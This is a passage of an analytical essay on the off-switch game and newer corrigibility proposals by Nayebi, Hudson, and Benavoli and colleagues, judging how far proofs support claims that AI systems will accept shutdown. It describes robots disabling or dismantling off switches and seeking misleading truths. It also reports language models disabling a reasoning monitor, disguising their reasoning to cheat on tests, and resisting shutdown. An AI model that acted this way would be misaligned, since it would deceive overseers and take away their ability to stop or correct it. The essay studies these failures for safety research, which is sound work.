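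The rates, whether high or low, wouldn't confirm or refute Theorem 1, because the tests don't show whether a language model meets the theorem's conditions. A model may comply because it has learned to follow instructions, or resist because it has learned to finish tasks or has misread which instruction took priority. If the human sometimes erred, even a robot that met every other condition could comply or resist, as the hotel robots did.

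A closer test would use one model and vary how strong its evidence is that its action is good and how often the overseer's past decisions have been wrong. If the model bypassed the overseer more often as either increased, roughly where the formula for Δ predicts, the off-switch game would at least describe its behaviour. If only the wording of the instructions mattered, the game would not describe that system, though the theorem would still be true.

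## Work out how much the theorem should raise confidence

A theorem that stays true however language models behave can't, by being true, tell anyone how they will behave. The seventh check is therefore to ask what the proof is evidence for, and how strong that evidence is. People who say that uncertainty makes AI systems defer may have any of three hypotheses in mind:

- Uncertainty about what a human wants can give a robot a reason to defer to her.
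- Uncertainty would have this effect in AI systems as people actually build them.
- The research direction is deep, meaning that it captures what makes the shutdown problem hard.

### What the proof does for each hypothesis

One sound example is enough to show that something can happen, and the first hotel robot, which strictly prefers to ask, is such an example. After checking the proof, a reader should be nearly certain of the first hypothesis. If she had concluded from Omohundro's argument that any useful goal-directed machine has a reason to resist its off switch, she should drop that conclusion. The remaining doubt is mostly about definitions, such as whether a robot that can't ignore the human's answer counts as deferring when it complies.

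Confidence in the second hypothesis should rise much less, because the theorem covers only robots that meet its conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a future AI system a 5% chance of meeting them, and that before reading the proof she gave a system that met the conditions a 70% chance of deferring. The proof raises the 70% to 100%, so her overall confidence that the future system will defer rises by 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 percentage points. Even if she had been sure that a system that met the conditions would resist, the rise would be only 5 points.

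The proof doesn't make the theorem's conditions any more likely to hold. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximising expected utility, but he notes that nothing in existing approaches, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Clark calls the premise that human interventions are informative "itself an engineering commitment", because behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how rational she is.

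### The likelihood ratio

For the third hypothesis the reader needs a way to weigh evidence that falls short of proof. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence | hypothesis true) / Pr(evidence | hypothesis false).

Her new odds on the hypothesis should be her earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

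The reader's evidence is that researchers looked for a simple game in which an uncertain robot defers, and found one. The theorem's truth alone is not evidence, because it is true whether or not the research direction is deep, and an ideal reasoner would already have known it. The researchers were likely to succeed if the idea is deep, but they also had a fair chance if it is shallow, because small games are easy to write and the modeller decides what goes into them.

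Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reader starts with a 20% belief that the direction is deep, and thinks researchers would find such a theorem with probability 0.9 if it is deep and 0.6 if it is shallow. Her starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, gives odds of 0.375, which raises her belief to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

She then hears about a relaxation test, in which somebody replaces one of the model's convenient assumptions with a more realistic one and checks whether the robot still defers. She thinks a deep idea would pass with probability 0.6 and a shallow one with probability 0.1.

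| What she learns | Probability if deep | Probability if shallow | Ratio | Belief that the direction is deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| Researchers found the theorem | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The idea then passes the test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 69% |
| The idea instead fails the test | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 14% |

A different starting belief would change the last column, but a ratio of 1.5 can't raise anyone's belief by more than about 10 percentage points. With these numbers, a failed search would have been more informative than the successful one. If capable researchers had looked for such a game and found none, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, and her belief would have fallen from 20% to about 6%.

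Anyone who thinks the theorem is strong evidence that the idea is deep has to claim that shallow ideas seldom produce theorems like it. If they did so only one time in ten, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and the proof alone would raise the reader's confidence in the idea to 69%.

### Why the ratio is probably close to 1

That claim is hard to defend for the off-switch game, partly because modellers can choose which game to analyse. Suppose a single game works with probability 0.9 if the idea is deep and 0.6 if it is shallow. A group that can try three independent games and publish whichever works will then succeed with probability 0.999 and 0.936 respectively. The ratio falls to 1.07, and the reader's belief rises only to 21%. Nothing suggests that the Berkeley group discarded failed models, but a good modeller doesn't need to, because she can often see which game will work before writing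 it down.

The result also follows from Good's older theorem on the value of information. Anyone who knew that theorem and thought of the switch as a source of information could have predicted the result, whether the idea was deep or shallow. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, their ratio is 1.04, and the reader again ends up at about 21%.

A defender can fairly reply that a short proof doesn't make an idea shallow, because the deep step may be seeing how an old theorem bears on a new problem. But then any depth lies in the choice of model, and the proof can't show that the choice was good.

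### Credible worlds

Economists have argued about this step from model to world for longer than alignment researchers have. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines it through two models Sugden admired. One is George Akerlof's market for used cars. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price p, owners offer only cars that are worth less than p to them. Their average value to their owners is p/2, so a buyer expects a car worth 0.75p to her and refuses to buy. As a result, no cars are sold. If owners and buyers are equally ignorant about individual cars, they trade as usual.

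The other model is Thomas Schelling's account of segregation. The reader scatters pennies and dimes on a board, leaving some squares empty, and moves any coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind. Even if each coin needs only a third of its neighbours to match, sharply separated districts tend to form. Sugden confirmed this on a computer.

Akerlof and Schelling each showed something about an imaginary world. Sugden argued that we can apply their results to real markets and cities only by induction, much as we might use housing in Baltimore and Detroit to predict what we'd find in Cleveland. In his view, we can trust the inference more if the model describes a world that could exist. He compared a good model to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but whose characters behave as such people would.

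The off-switch game resembles Akerlof's model in that it holds the human fixed and compares a robot that is certain with one that is uncertain, as Akerlof compared informed sellers with ignorant ones. But Akerlof and Schelling were explaining observed facts, such as the low price of nearly new cars and the segregation of American cities. In 2017 nobody could point to robots that deferred because they were uncertain. The argument had to be purely a prediction that designers will make robots uncertain and that the robots will then defer, because uncertainty causes deference in the game. It therefore depends entirely on whether the game is credible.

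For Sugden, a model is credible only if its assumptions fit together and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. If a model makes people hyper-rational in one place and muddled in another for no clear reason, readers will suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a predetermined result. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human can't correctly write down what she wants, while Theorem 1 assumes that she never misjudges a proposed action. These assumptions fit together well enough for choosing a hotel, since people often recognise a good one without being able to list everything that makes it good. They fit less well for a plan to change the climate, whose effects she may be unable to follow. The game is therefore more credible as a model of a modest assistant than of the powerful systems that made people worry about off switches.

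Sugden also recommended stripping a model down to see which assumptions its conclusions depend on. Akerlof assumed that traders are risk-neutral, but this only simplifies the algebra, and nothing suggests that his main conclusion depends on it. The off-switch theorem, however, depends heavily on the assumption that the human is reliable, because Δ can be negative without it.

*Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* weighs this account against two others: that models isolate the powers of particular causes, and that they explore concepts that may later contribute to an explanation. Hadfield-Menell's description of assistance games as an analytical tool fits the concept-exploration account. On that reading, the off-switch game was never meant to predict how real machines behave. It therefore can't be faulted for predicting badly, but nobody should cite it as a reason to expect real machines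 to defer.

### Agreement between models

Another way to gain confidence is to see whether different models give the same answer. The population biologist Richard Levins defended this method, called robustness analysis, in 1966. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes his slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model contains false assumptions, but if several models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions.

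Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993, arguing among other things that robustness lacks a proper definition. Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, took a middle position, arguing that robustness analysis in evolutionary genetics is a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

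How much further models of the off-switch game should raise confidence depends on how independent they are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* uses a differently built model and also finds that the robot defers to a fully rational human, and Wängberg and colleagues allowed the robot to have any beliefs at all. But in all these models the robot maximises the human's expected payoff, and when the human is also perfectly rational, deference follows almost immediately. More models with both features would add very little confidence.

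A robot defers when it estimates that the human's answer is a better guide than its own judgement. This more modest result still holds when researchers change the human's rationality, the number of rounds or the players' information. It covers the cases in which deference fails, such as the file-deleting robot and Carey's faulty robot, as well as those in which it holds. It supports the first hypothesis, but it is close to common sense and gives no protection when the robot's estimate is wrong.

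Independence matters just as much for failures. Deference broke down when researchers let the human make mistakes, gave the robot private information or gave it the wrong formula. If the imaginary reader counts these as three independent failed tests, her confidence that the idea is deep falls from 27% to about 3%. That is too large a drop, because all three changes caused failure in a similar way, by making the robot trust the human's answer less than its own judgement. Counting them as a single failure gives 14%. If she also thinks the later results on planning and hidden information were twice as likely if the idea is deep as if it is shallow, her confidence returns to 25%, close to the original 27%.

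She may also doubt that the idea failed. It did fail if the idea was that uncertain robots defer. If the idea was that the value of the human's information determines when they defer, the tests look more like successes, because the formula for Δ correctly marks where deference stops in the one-round games. But somebody who claims those successes can't use them to reassure people that uncertain robots will defer.

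### How-possibly explanations

Philosophers of science have also asked what toy models explain. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguished models that show how something actually happens from models that show only how it could. They raised the worry that toy models are no better than "mathematized science fiction", and answered it by dividing toy models into two groups.

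Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, and autonomous if it doesn't. Their example of an embedded model is one planet going round the Sun, with all the other planets left out. An astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to add Jupiter and calculate how much difference it makes. Schelling's board is an autonomous model, so there is no such theory to use in this way. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded models can explain how things actually happen if certain conditions hold, while some autonomous models are best read as showing how things could happen.

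The off-switch game does belong to a theory, since it applies expected utility theory and game theory. But neither is a well-confirmed account of how trained AI systems choose, so no established theory lets an engineer correct the game's answer for a language model as the astronomer can correct hers for Jupiter. For today's systems, then, the game is closer to Schelling's board, and it explains how a machine could come to prefer keeping its off switch, which is the first hypothesis. The game's status would change for a robot that explicitly computed expected payoffs, as AssistanceZero roughly does, because engineers would have built the robot to fit the theory.

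### Chameleons

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, was more worried about how people use models. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) used the name for models whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply to it without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, explained that somebody first builds a "bookshelf" model, whose terms seem to refer to real things and whose assumptions aren't unrealistic enough for readers to reject out of hand, and that problems start when people take it off the shelf and use it.

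*The Off-Switch Game* could serve as a bookshelf model. It names its parts "robot", "human" and "off switch", states its conditions in the theorem, and lists several limits in its conclusion. The same result became a chameleon on Russell's 2019 slide and in his New York Times article, which both left out the condition that the human is rational. Whether the theorem misleads people therefore depends on which version they see.

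Pfleiderer wanted models to pass a "reality filter" before anyone took them seriously as a basis for policy or even for empirical testing. Hatcher and Minford (2023) disagreed in *Chameleon models in economics*, arguing that we should rigorously test a model with dubious assumptions instead of rejecting it in advance. A laboratory can test the off-switch game on a contained system without first settling whether the game's assumptions are plausible. But if a developer relies on the theorem for a powerful system, a failed test may be the accident the switch was meant to prevent, so the model must pass Pfleiderer's filter first.

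An AI system might also pass the test by deferring about as often as the formula for Δ predicts, without calculating anything like an expected payoff. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a similar case from econophysics, which applies statistical physics to economies. The model represents people as gas molecules that exchange money when they collide. These people have no preferences, expectations or rationality, yet the model reproduces the general shape of real income distributions. If the off-switch formula succeeded in the same way, it would be a useful summary of the system's behaviour under the conditions of the test, but there would be less reason to trust it elsewhere.

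### Neth's dilemma

Neth concluded that any proof that AI agents will defer or be beneficial must make assumptions about how the agents reason and what they know. Strong assumptions, such as exact updating and perfect access to people's preferences, yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems. Weak assumptions apply to more systems but aren't enough to prove much.

The dilemma is especially hard to escape if the robot must always defer. If an agent has any chance of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information, just as any chance of human error means that some robot will be confident enough not to ask. Neth accepts that a robot might still defer most of the time, but he doesn't think this is enough for a system that people call provably beneficial.

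If we give up "always", the dilemma becomes a trade-off that we can calculate. Take a robot that leans towards booking a hotel and, like the earlier hotel robots, thinks that all values within a range 100 wide are equally likely. The table gives the highest confidence it can have that the booking is good and still be sure to defer, for a given limit on the human's error rate:

| Highest error rate assumed | Highest confidence at which deference is certain |
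|---|---|
| 0% | Any, with a tie at 100% |
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 75% |

A designer who can assume only that the human errs at most 5% of the time gets no guarantee for a robot that is 90% sure. To use the table, she would have to limit both the human's mistakes and the robot's confidence, even as the robot learns. The table also depends on the robot computing payoffs correctly and knowing how reliable the human is.

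Neth accepts that somebody may find assumptions that are "just right", weak enough to cover nearly all plausible AI agents but strong enough to prove something worthwhile. He isn't confident that anyone will, because people know so little about what such agents will be like. Carey and Everitt's proof avoids assumptions about the robot's beliefs only by assuming that the robot is obedient. Neth also says that his argument is compatible with the broad idea of teaching AI systems what people want as they go along, but he thinks the idea needs more solid foundations.

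### What toy models are good for

Neth's own work is a good defence of toy models. He could calculate that the second hotel robot stops deferring at an error rate of 1.2% because the Berkeley group had defined deference exactly. The same precision let Garber and colleagues write down a table of payoffs in which a rational human does better if the robot sometimes doesn't ask her, and it lets a careful reader find the swapped cases in Equation 4. The statement that humble machines will be safe can't be tested this way, because its defenders can always say that the machine in the counterexample wasn't humble in the right way.

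The game also exposed assumptions hidden in the common-sense idea that a helper who is unsure should ask. Writing the idea as a game forces the author to specify who answers, how often that person is right, what else the robot can learn from, and whether it must accept the answer.

Negative theorems can be useful in a similar way. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Such a result gives a designer a list of conditions, at least one of which she may have to drop. Clark notes that Thornley went on to propose agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about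 its objective.

If that proposal works, uncertainty is only one route to an agent that accepts shutdown, which counts somewhat against the third hypothesis. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines both approaches. It keeps the robot's three moves from the off-switch game and adds incomplete preferences and utilities that can rank one value above any amount of another. Researchers are still building on the model eight years later, which is some evidence that it is useful. It is weaker evidence that the model is right, since researchers also build on a model because it is familiar and easy to work with.

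This defence is about what toy models help researchers find out, which can be a great deal even when the first theorem is weak evidence. In the invented example, the proof moved the reader's belief in depth by 7 percentage points. The relaxation test needs a precise model to relax, and before she knows the result, she should expect it to move her belief by about 20 points on average. Her belief would rise by 42 points if the idea passes and fall by 13 if it fails, which is more likely.

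## Apply the checks to formal proposals of 2025 and 2026

Critics have had nine years to find the limits of the off-switch game. A new proposal comes without that record, so its readers have to ask the questions themselves:

1. What exactly did the authors prove, and under which conditions?
2. Does the result survive a human who errs, or a robot that reasons imperfectly?
3. Does it survive more rounds, costly questions and private information?
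4. Can the failure that people fear happen in the model?
5. Do the authors' claims match the proof?
6. Has the idea produced working systems, or results that nobody built into it?
7. How likely was such a theorem if the idea is shallow?

Three recent proposals try to make a robot accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty alone. One rewards deference directly, another changes how the robot scores its actions, and the third changes which outcomes the robot can compare.

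### Deference as the first priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from Garber and colleagues' game, in which robot and human each have private information, and lets the robot send messages too. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for deferring, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
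| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the probability that the switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, otherwise −1 |
| Caution | 0, minus the average change in some auxiliary goals, such as preserving the power supply |
| Task | What the outcome is worth to the human, from −B to B |

The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list. Theorem 1 also requires

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
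- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the smallest caution penalty other than zero. Every best strategy then defers, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and incurs no caution penalty. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible.

The proof changes one choice at a time. If the robot defers where it would have acted, it gains 2α₁ on the first term and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on the others. The first inequality guarantees that the gain is larger than the loss. With B = 1, c = 1 and weights of 12, 7, 6, 4 and 1, deferring gains 24 and loses at most 18, whatever the robot believes about the human. The proof doesn't use the weight on switch access, because deferring can't damage the switch in this game.

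So the robot defers because its designer rewards deference more than everything else combined. Such a theorem could almost certainly be proved whether or not the idea is deep, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Nayebi adds a specific list of terms and the weights that keep them in order of priority.

Under Nayebi's scheme, the robot defers even to a human who makes mistakes. The second hotel robot didn't ask a human who erred 10% of the time, because asking would have lost it 3.6. Nayebi's robot would ask and accept the loss. It would also defer to the toddler in the self-driving car. But a wrong prior does less damage under this scheme. The robot that wrongly believed hotels were worth between −10 and 90 booked at once and got 10, whereas Nayebi's would ask and get 16.7.

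Nayebi proves that a robot's deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the robot's action is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1. If a careless human approves everything, a perfectly deferential robot produces −2. Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt to guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average. The human must be vigilant, and switching off must be worth at least 0 on average.

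The scheme also handles Carey's sign error, if the error is in the task term. The faulty robot still values the risky action at 2 or 54 (rescaled to fit within B), but that can't outweigh the reward for deferring, so the robot asks, and a human who knows the danger refuses.

But the robot also chooses what to tell her. In the last step of the proof, it picks the true message that scores best on the task term, given how she will respond. A robot with a sign error would therefore look for true statements that get the risky action approved. It might describe a hotel's pool and leave out the building work next door. In the workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, Nayebi answers that the caution term blocks misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes, but this doesn't cover those that lead to reversible ones.

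The caution term also penalises the effects of actions the human approves, because it compares the world after her answer with a world in which the robot did nothing. Theorem 1 assumes that some true message brings the penalty to zero. Suppose instead that the only auxiliary goal is keeping money in her account, and every booking changes the balance. With the weights above, an approved booking gains at most 1 on the task term and loses 4 on the caution term. The robot therefore does best by finding true statements that make her refuse, which in this game means switching the robot off. Soares and colleagues wrote their third condition to rule out that incentive.

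### What Nayebi's terms must get right

Engineers would have to learn most of these terms from data, and Theorem 2 bounds the damage from learning them imperfectly. Let e be the planning error plus four times the error in the learned score. The probability that the robot fails to defer, lies or incurs a caution penalty is then at most

e × (1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃),

where the three margins M measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three inequalities. In the example they are 6, 6 and 2, so the bound is 5e/6. Keeping it below 1% requires e below 0.012, and hence an error below 0.003 in a score that runs from −30 to 19.

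The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error across all possible histories. Suppose the learned score is right except in one history in a million, where it is wrong by 30. The mean-squared error is 0.0009, but the largest error is 30 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A robot that maximises the learned score also has a reason to seek out the histories where that score is too high.

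Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds, but its conditions are very hard to meet. Deferring now may change what happens later, so the margins have to exceed anything the robot could lose in later rounds. An appendix to the 2025 version states that suitable weights exist if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 (for c = 1), and recommends clipping the rewards otherwise. Solving the three conditions together gives a stricter limit of 1/11, because a larger weight on deference also raises the possible later losses. Below that limit, the robot gives the next round less than 1/11 of the weight it gives the current one. Clipping every round's reward to the same range doesn't make the argument work once γ reaches 1/2, since it shrinks the present gain along with the later losses.

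The bound also worsens with every round. At γ = 0.05, playing five rounds multiplies it by 168,421. The accompanying guarantee of net benefit holds only if every safe history is worth the maximum, B, in each round and the error is zero.

Two other parts of the result are weaker than they sound. Successors obey shutdown because Nayebi defines the action of creating one so that it inherits the same five terms. And the efficient test for whether an agent is safe over a limited number of steps doesn't match its own definition of safety. The definition requires a zero probability of misbehaviour, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs would normally pass. (Over an unlimited time, Nayebi proves, no program can decide the question for every agent.)

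Nayebi called the 2025 version the first implementable framework for corrigibility, and the workshop version the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". "Complete" is fair for the single-round game if a message with no caution penalty always exists, but too strong for the multi-round game. Neither version reports an experiment. In the 2025 version, Nayebi does suggest how to measure each term, such as using a language model's probability of stopping to measure deference and fact-checking scores to measure truthfulness. Nayebi is more cautious in the workshop version and acknowledges that the results aren't a turn-key solution for current language models.

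### Acting as though updates could be refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes almost any existing goal and changes how the robot scores its actions. Every action now comes with a choice to accept or refuse any change to the robot's goal that people request while it acts. Shutdown counts as one such change. The robot predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all changes, and receives this prediction immediately as its reward:

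reward = predicted value of the action if the robot refuses, plus a bonus δ if it accepts.

Nothing that happens later affects the reward. For the coffee robot, coffee is worth 10 and the chance of shutdown is one in five. Let disabling the switch first cost 1, and let δ be 0.1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Fetch coffee, accept shutdown | 8 | 10.1 |
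| Disable switch first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable switch first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the robot refuses shutdown. If its designers forbid refusal, it disables the switch. With the transformed goal, it goes straight for the coffee and lets people stop it.

The transformation resembles utility indifference but avoids the coin problem, in which Soares and colleagues' agent built an arm to press its own shutdown button if a coin landed tails. Hudson's agent evaluates the arm as though the agent would refuse to shut down when the button was pressed. Pressing the button would then change nothing, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm and doesn't build it.

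Hudson defines corrigibility in terms of incentives. A goal is corrigible if the same actions would be best even if requested changes to the goal silently failed in some future situations and the old goal persisted there, whichever situations those were. The definition covers only requests made through designated channels, so the robot may still resist a stranger who tampers with it.

Theorem 3.1 applies to every goal that places no value on the robot's goal itself. The transformed version of such a goal is corrigible. If what happens after an action doesn't depend on the goal behind it, the transformed version also has a best strategy that takes the same actions as the original, apart from accepting changes, and earns the same expected reward until somebody requests a change. This condition may fail if people treat a robot differently once they know its goal, though Hudson expects them to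 be more cooperative with a corrigible robot.

The safety of the switch depends on a condition, stated in a footnote, that every other way of preventing a change costs the robot something. Suppose the coffee robot can dismantle the switch at no cost and gain 0.01 by using the parts. Dismantling it and "accepting" shutdown scores 10.11, so the robot dismantles it. Its goal still counts as corrigible, because the robot would want the parts even if shutdown orders had no effect. Carey found that utility indifference is sensitive to tiny differences in the same way. Hudson acknowledges that a robot may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect and suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour. The bonus for accepting doesn't help, because the robot earns it by choosing to accept, whether or not the switch works, and so has no reason to repair a broken one.

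On the fourth question, the transformation does better than the off-switch game. It works on a goal with a sign error just as it does on a correct one, so Carey's faulty robot would start the risky action but let the human stop it. The human still has to notice in time, and Hudson grants that a robot could do great damage before anyone asks it to stop.

More basically, training might not produce such a robot. The argument requires a robot that cares only about the reward for its present action, yet predicts long-term consequences well enough to compute that reward. Hudson thinks short-sighted goals are as reasonable a default assumption for a trained network as long-term ones, but does not claim to be certain. A network that learned a long-term goal instead would have the usual reasons to resist, and a built-in way to refuse. Carey wanted the opposite arrangement, in which a small verified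 module overrides everything else.

Hudson extends the method to successors by penalising the creation of any agent that isn't corrigible. This requires a known list of the actions that create one, which Hudson leaves to future work.

### Hudson's experiments

The August 2026 revision reports three experiments. In the first, a simulated robot had to cross two tiles on the way to a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated channel. The robot could disable either tile by pressing a button, and Hudson wanted it to disable only the undesignated one.

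With both tiles active, transformed robots accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the signal occurred. Standard robots did so in 6%. As in the coffee argument, robots that couldn't refuse shutdown often disabled the designated tile instead, doing so in 80% of runs when the other tile was already off.

Another comparison is less informative. Some robots received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, but accepted it in only 9% of runs. They evidently hadn't learned the behaviour their reward favoured, perhaps because all the robots had first practised refusing. So the experiment partly measures how easy each reward is to learn.

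The second experiment tested a change of goal. Robots earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered a request to switch to picking only ripe fruit. Transformed robots accepted 95–98% of these requests, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard robots accepted about 5%. Robots that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the fruit that triggered the request. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96% accepted) but not when it was scarce (74%).

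The third used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave each of them 64 programming tasks whose tests only a cheating program could pass, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it detected cheating. When the prompt asked them to pass without getting caught and gave them a command to disable the monitor, they used the command 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they used it 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

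However, the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that was just following instructions would produce the same result. A control prompt that only forbade disabling the monitor would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Hudson doesn't report one. The gridworlds are therefore better evidence for the mechanism, though they are much less like the systems in use.

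### Outcomes that the robot doesn't compare

Thornley's proposal changes the robot's preferences so that it has none between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. For example, a robot might judge hotels by location and comfort, and prefer one hotel to another only if it is better on both. It has no preference between a hotel that scores 9 for location and 3 for comfort and one that scores 5 and 8. If the first hotel's comfort rises to 4, the robot still has no preference, whereas an indifferent robot would now choose the improved hotel.

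As Hudson describes the proposal, the robot compares only histories of the same length. Suppose the coffee robot runs for two hours unless people switch it off after one. The two-hour histories are worth 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch also eliminates the one-hour histories, but the robot doesn't count that as a gain, because it doesn't prefer two hours to one. It therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

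One of Hudson's two objections is that the proposal can make the robot less useful. Suppose shutdown after an hour is 99% likely. A quick method makes 8 cups in the first hour and 10 by the end of the second, while a slow one makes 0 and then 11. On average, the quick method produces 8.02 cups and the slow one 0.11. But the quick method is better only in short histories, so a rule that never weighs them against long ones gives the robot no reason to choose it.

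The other objection concerns safety. A robot with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a shutdown command would plan its two-hour histories as if it were sure to keep running. Hudson concludes that the proposal falls short of ensuring corrigibility.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon (December 2025), also uses incomplete preferences, but assigns them to the human. In RLHF, annotators usually have no way to say that neither of two answers is better. An annotator who can't compare the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always compare them will treat the change as an error.

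That can make the robot stop deferring to her even though she never made a mistake. Suppose she can't compare the options in 3% of questions and tosses a coin for those. If the robot counts half of these answers as mistakes, it estimates an error rate of 1.5%. The second hotel robot stopped deferring at about 1.2%, so it would stop asking her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her say that she can't choose, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one.

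For shutdown itself, they use a different tool. They first assume that the value of an outcome is the value of the task plus a separate value for obeying or evading shutdown. If that second value is fixed, the robot will always lean towards staying on or always towards stopping, whatever the human orders, so the value has to depend on her order. Its size also affects whether the robot obeys. If evading an order lowers an outcome's value by 100, the robot obeys when fetching coffee worth 10 but evades when the task is worth 1,000.

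They therefore give obedience lexical priority, so the robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of task value can then make up for disobedience, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in the title. Nayebi gets a similar effect with ordinary weights by capping the task's value at B.

Under strict priority, a robot that is unsure whether it will obey may neglect its task. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shutdown order and can halve that chance by testing its microphone all day. If it ranks options first by their probability of obedience, it tests the microphone and never fetches the coffee. Designers could tell it to ignore very small probabilities, but they would have to choose a threshold, and the guarantee would no longer be absolute.

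The evidence beyond the proofs concerns the assistance game. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned a single best estimate of the human's utility from 30 noisy choices never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty in different ways deferred in some games and made broadly similar decisions. This supports learning with uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn lexical priority, which Benavoli and colleagues call hard to learn from preference data. They also cite a discouraging result from Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown tests, in which declaring a priority wasn't enough to create it. Instructions in a language model's system prompt are supposed to take precedence over the user's, yet most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt.

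### The proposals against the checks

| Question | Nayebi | Hudson | Incomplete preferences and lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most demanding condition | Accurate scores in every possible history | A robot that cares only about its present reward; tampering always costs something | Preferences that training may not produce |
| A human who errs | Robot still defers, at a cost to her | Robot still accepts shutdown, even if mistaken | Robot still obeys under lexical priority |
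| Many rounds | Only for an extremely short-sighted robot | Covered | Unknown for lexical priority |
| A wrong objective | Tolerates a wrong task term, but not large errors in the other terms | Tolerates a wrong goal | Tolerates a wrong task value, but not a wrong shutdown preference |
| Claim and proof | "Complete" is too strong for many rounds | "No cost" holds until somebody requests a change | A solution if designers can instil the priority |
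| Evidence beyond proof | No experiments | Two gridworlds; a prompt test without a control | Simulations of deference |
| Would a large trained system behave this way? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Hudson's proposal has the most evidence of the three and requires the least knowledge of what people want. All three work better than the off-switch game when the robot has been given the wrong task, because none makes obedience depend on the robot's opinion of the task, but each still requires designers to get something else right.

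### Where the checks can mislead

Any theorem fails if you remove the right condition, so such a failure is not enough to reject an idea. It matters whether engineers can enforce the condition. They can probably make dismantling a switch disadvantageous, for instance by ensuring that its parts are useless for anything else, but they can't make a human infallible. A reader who only counted broken conditions would treat both problems as equally serious.

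The checks can also be unfair to an idea that is sound but incomplete. Hudson's transformation does nothing to prevent damage before the human reacts, but it was meant to remove one incentive, and designers could apply it to a goal that already includes a caution term. Someone would still need to prove that the combination keeps both properties. Researchers would be less likely to do that work if they rejected each part for not solving the whole problem.

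Young proposals tend to do badly on the sixth question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined assistance games in 2016, but AssistanceZero did not appear until 2025. Someone looking for a large working system in 2018 would have found none and might have given up on the approach too early. The lack of experiments is a reason to withhold confidence from Nayebi's scheme, but it is only weak evidence that the scheme would fail.

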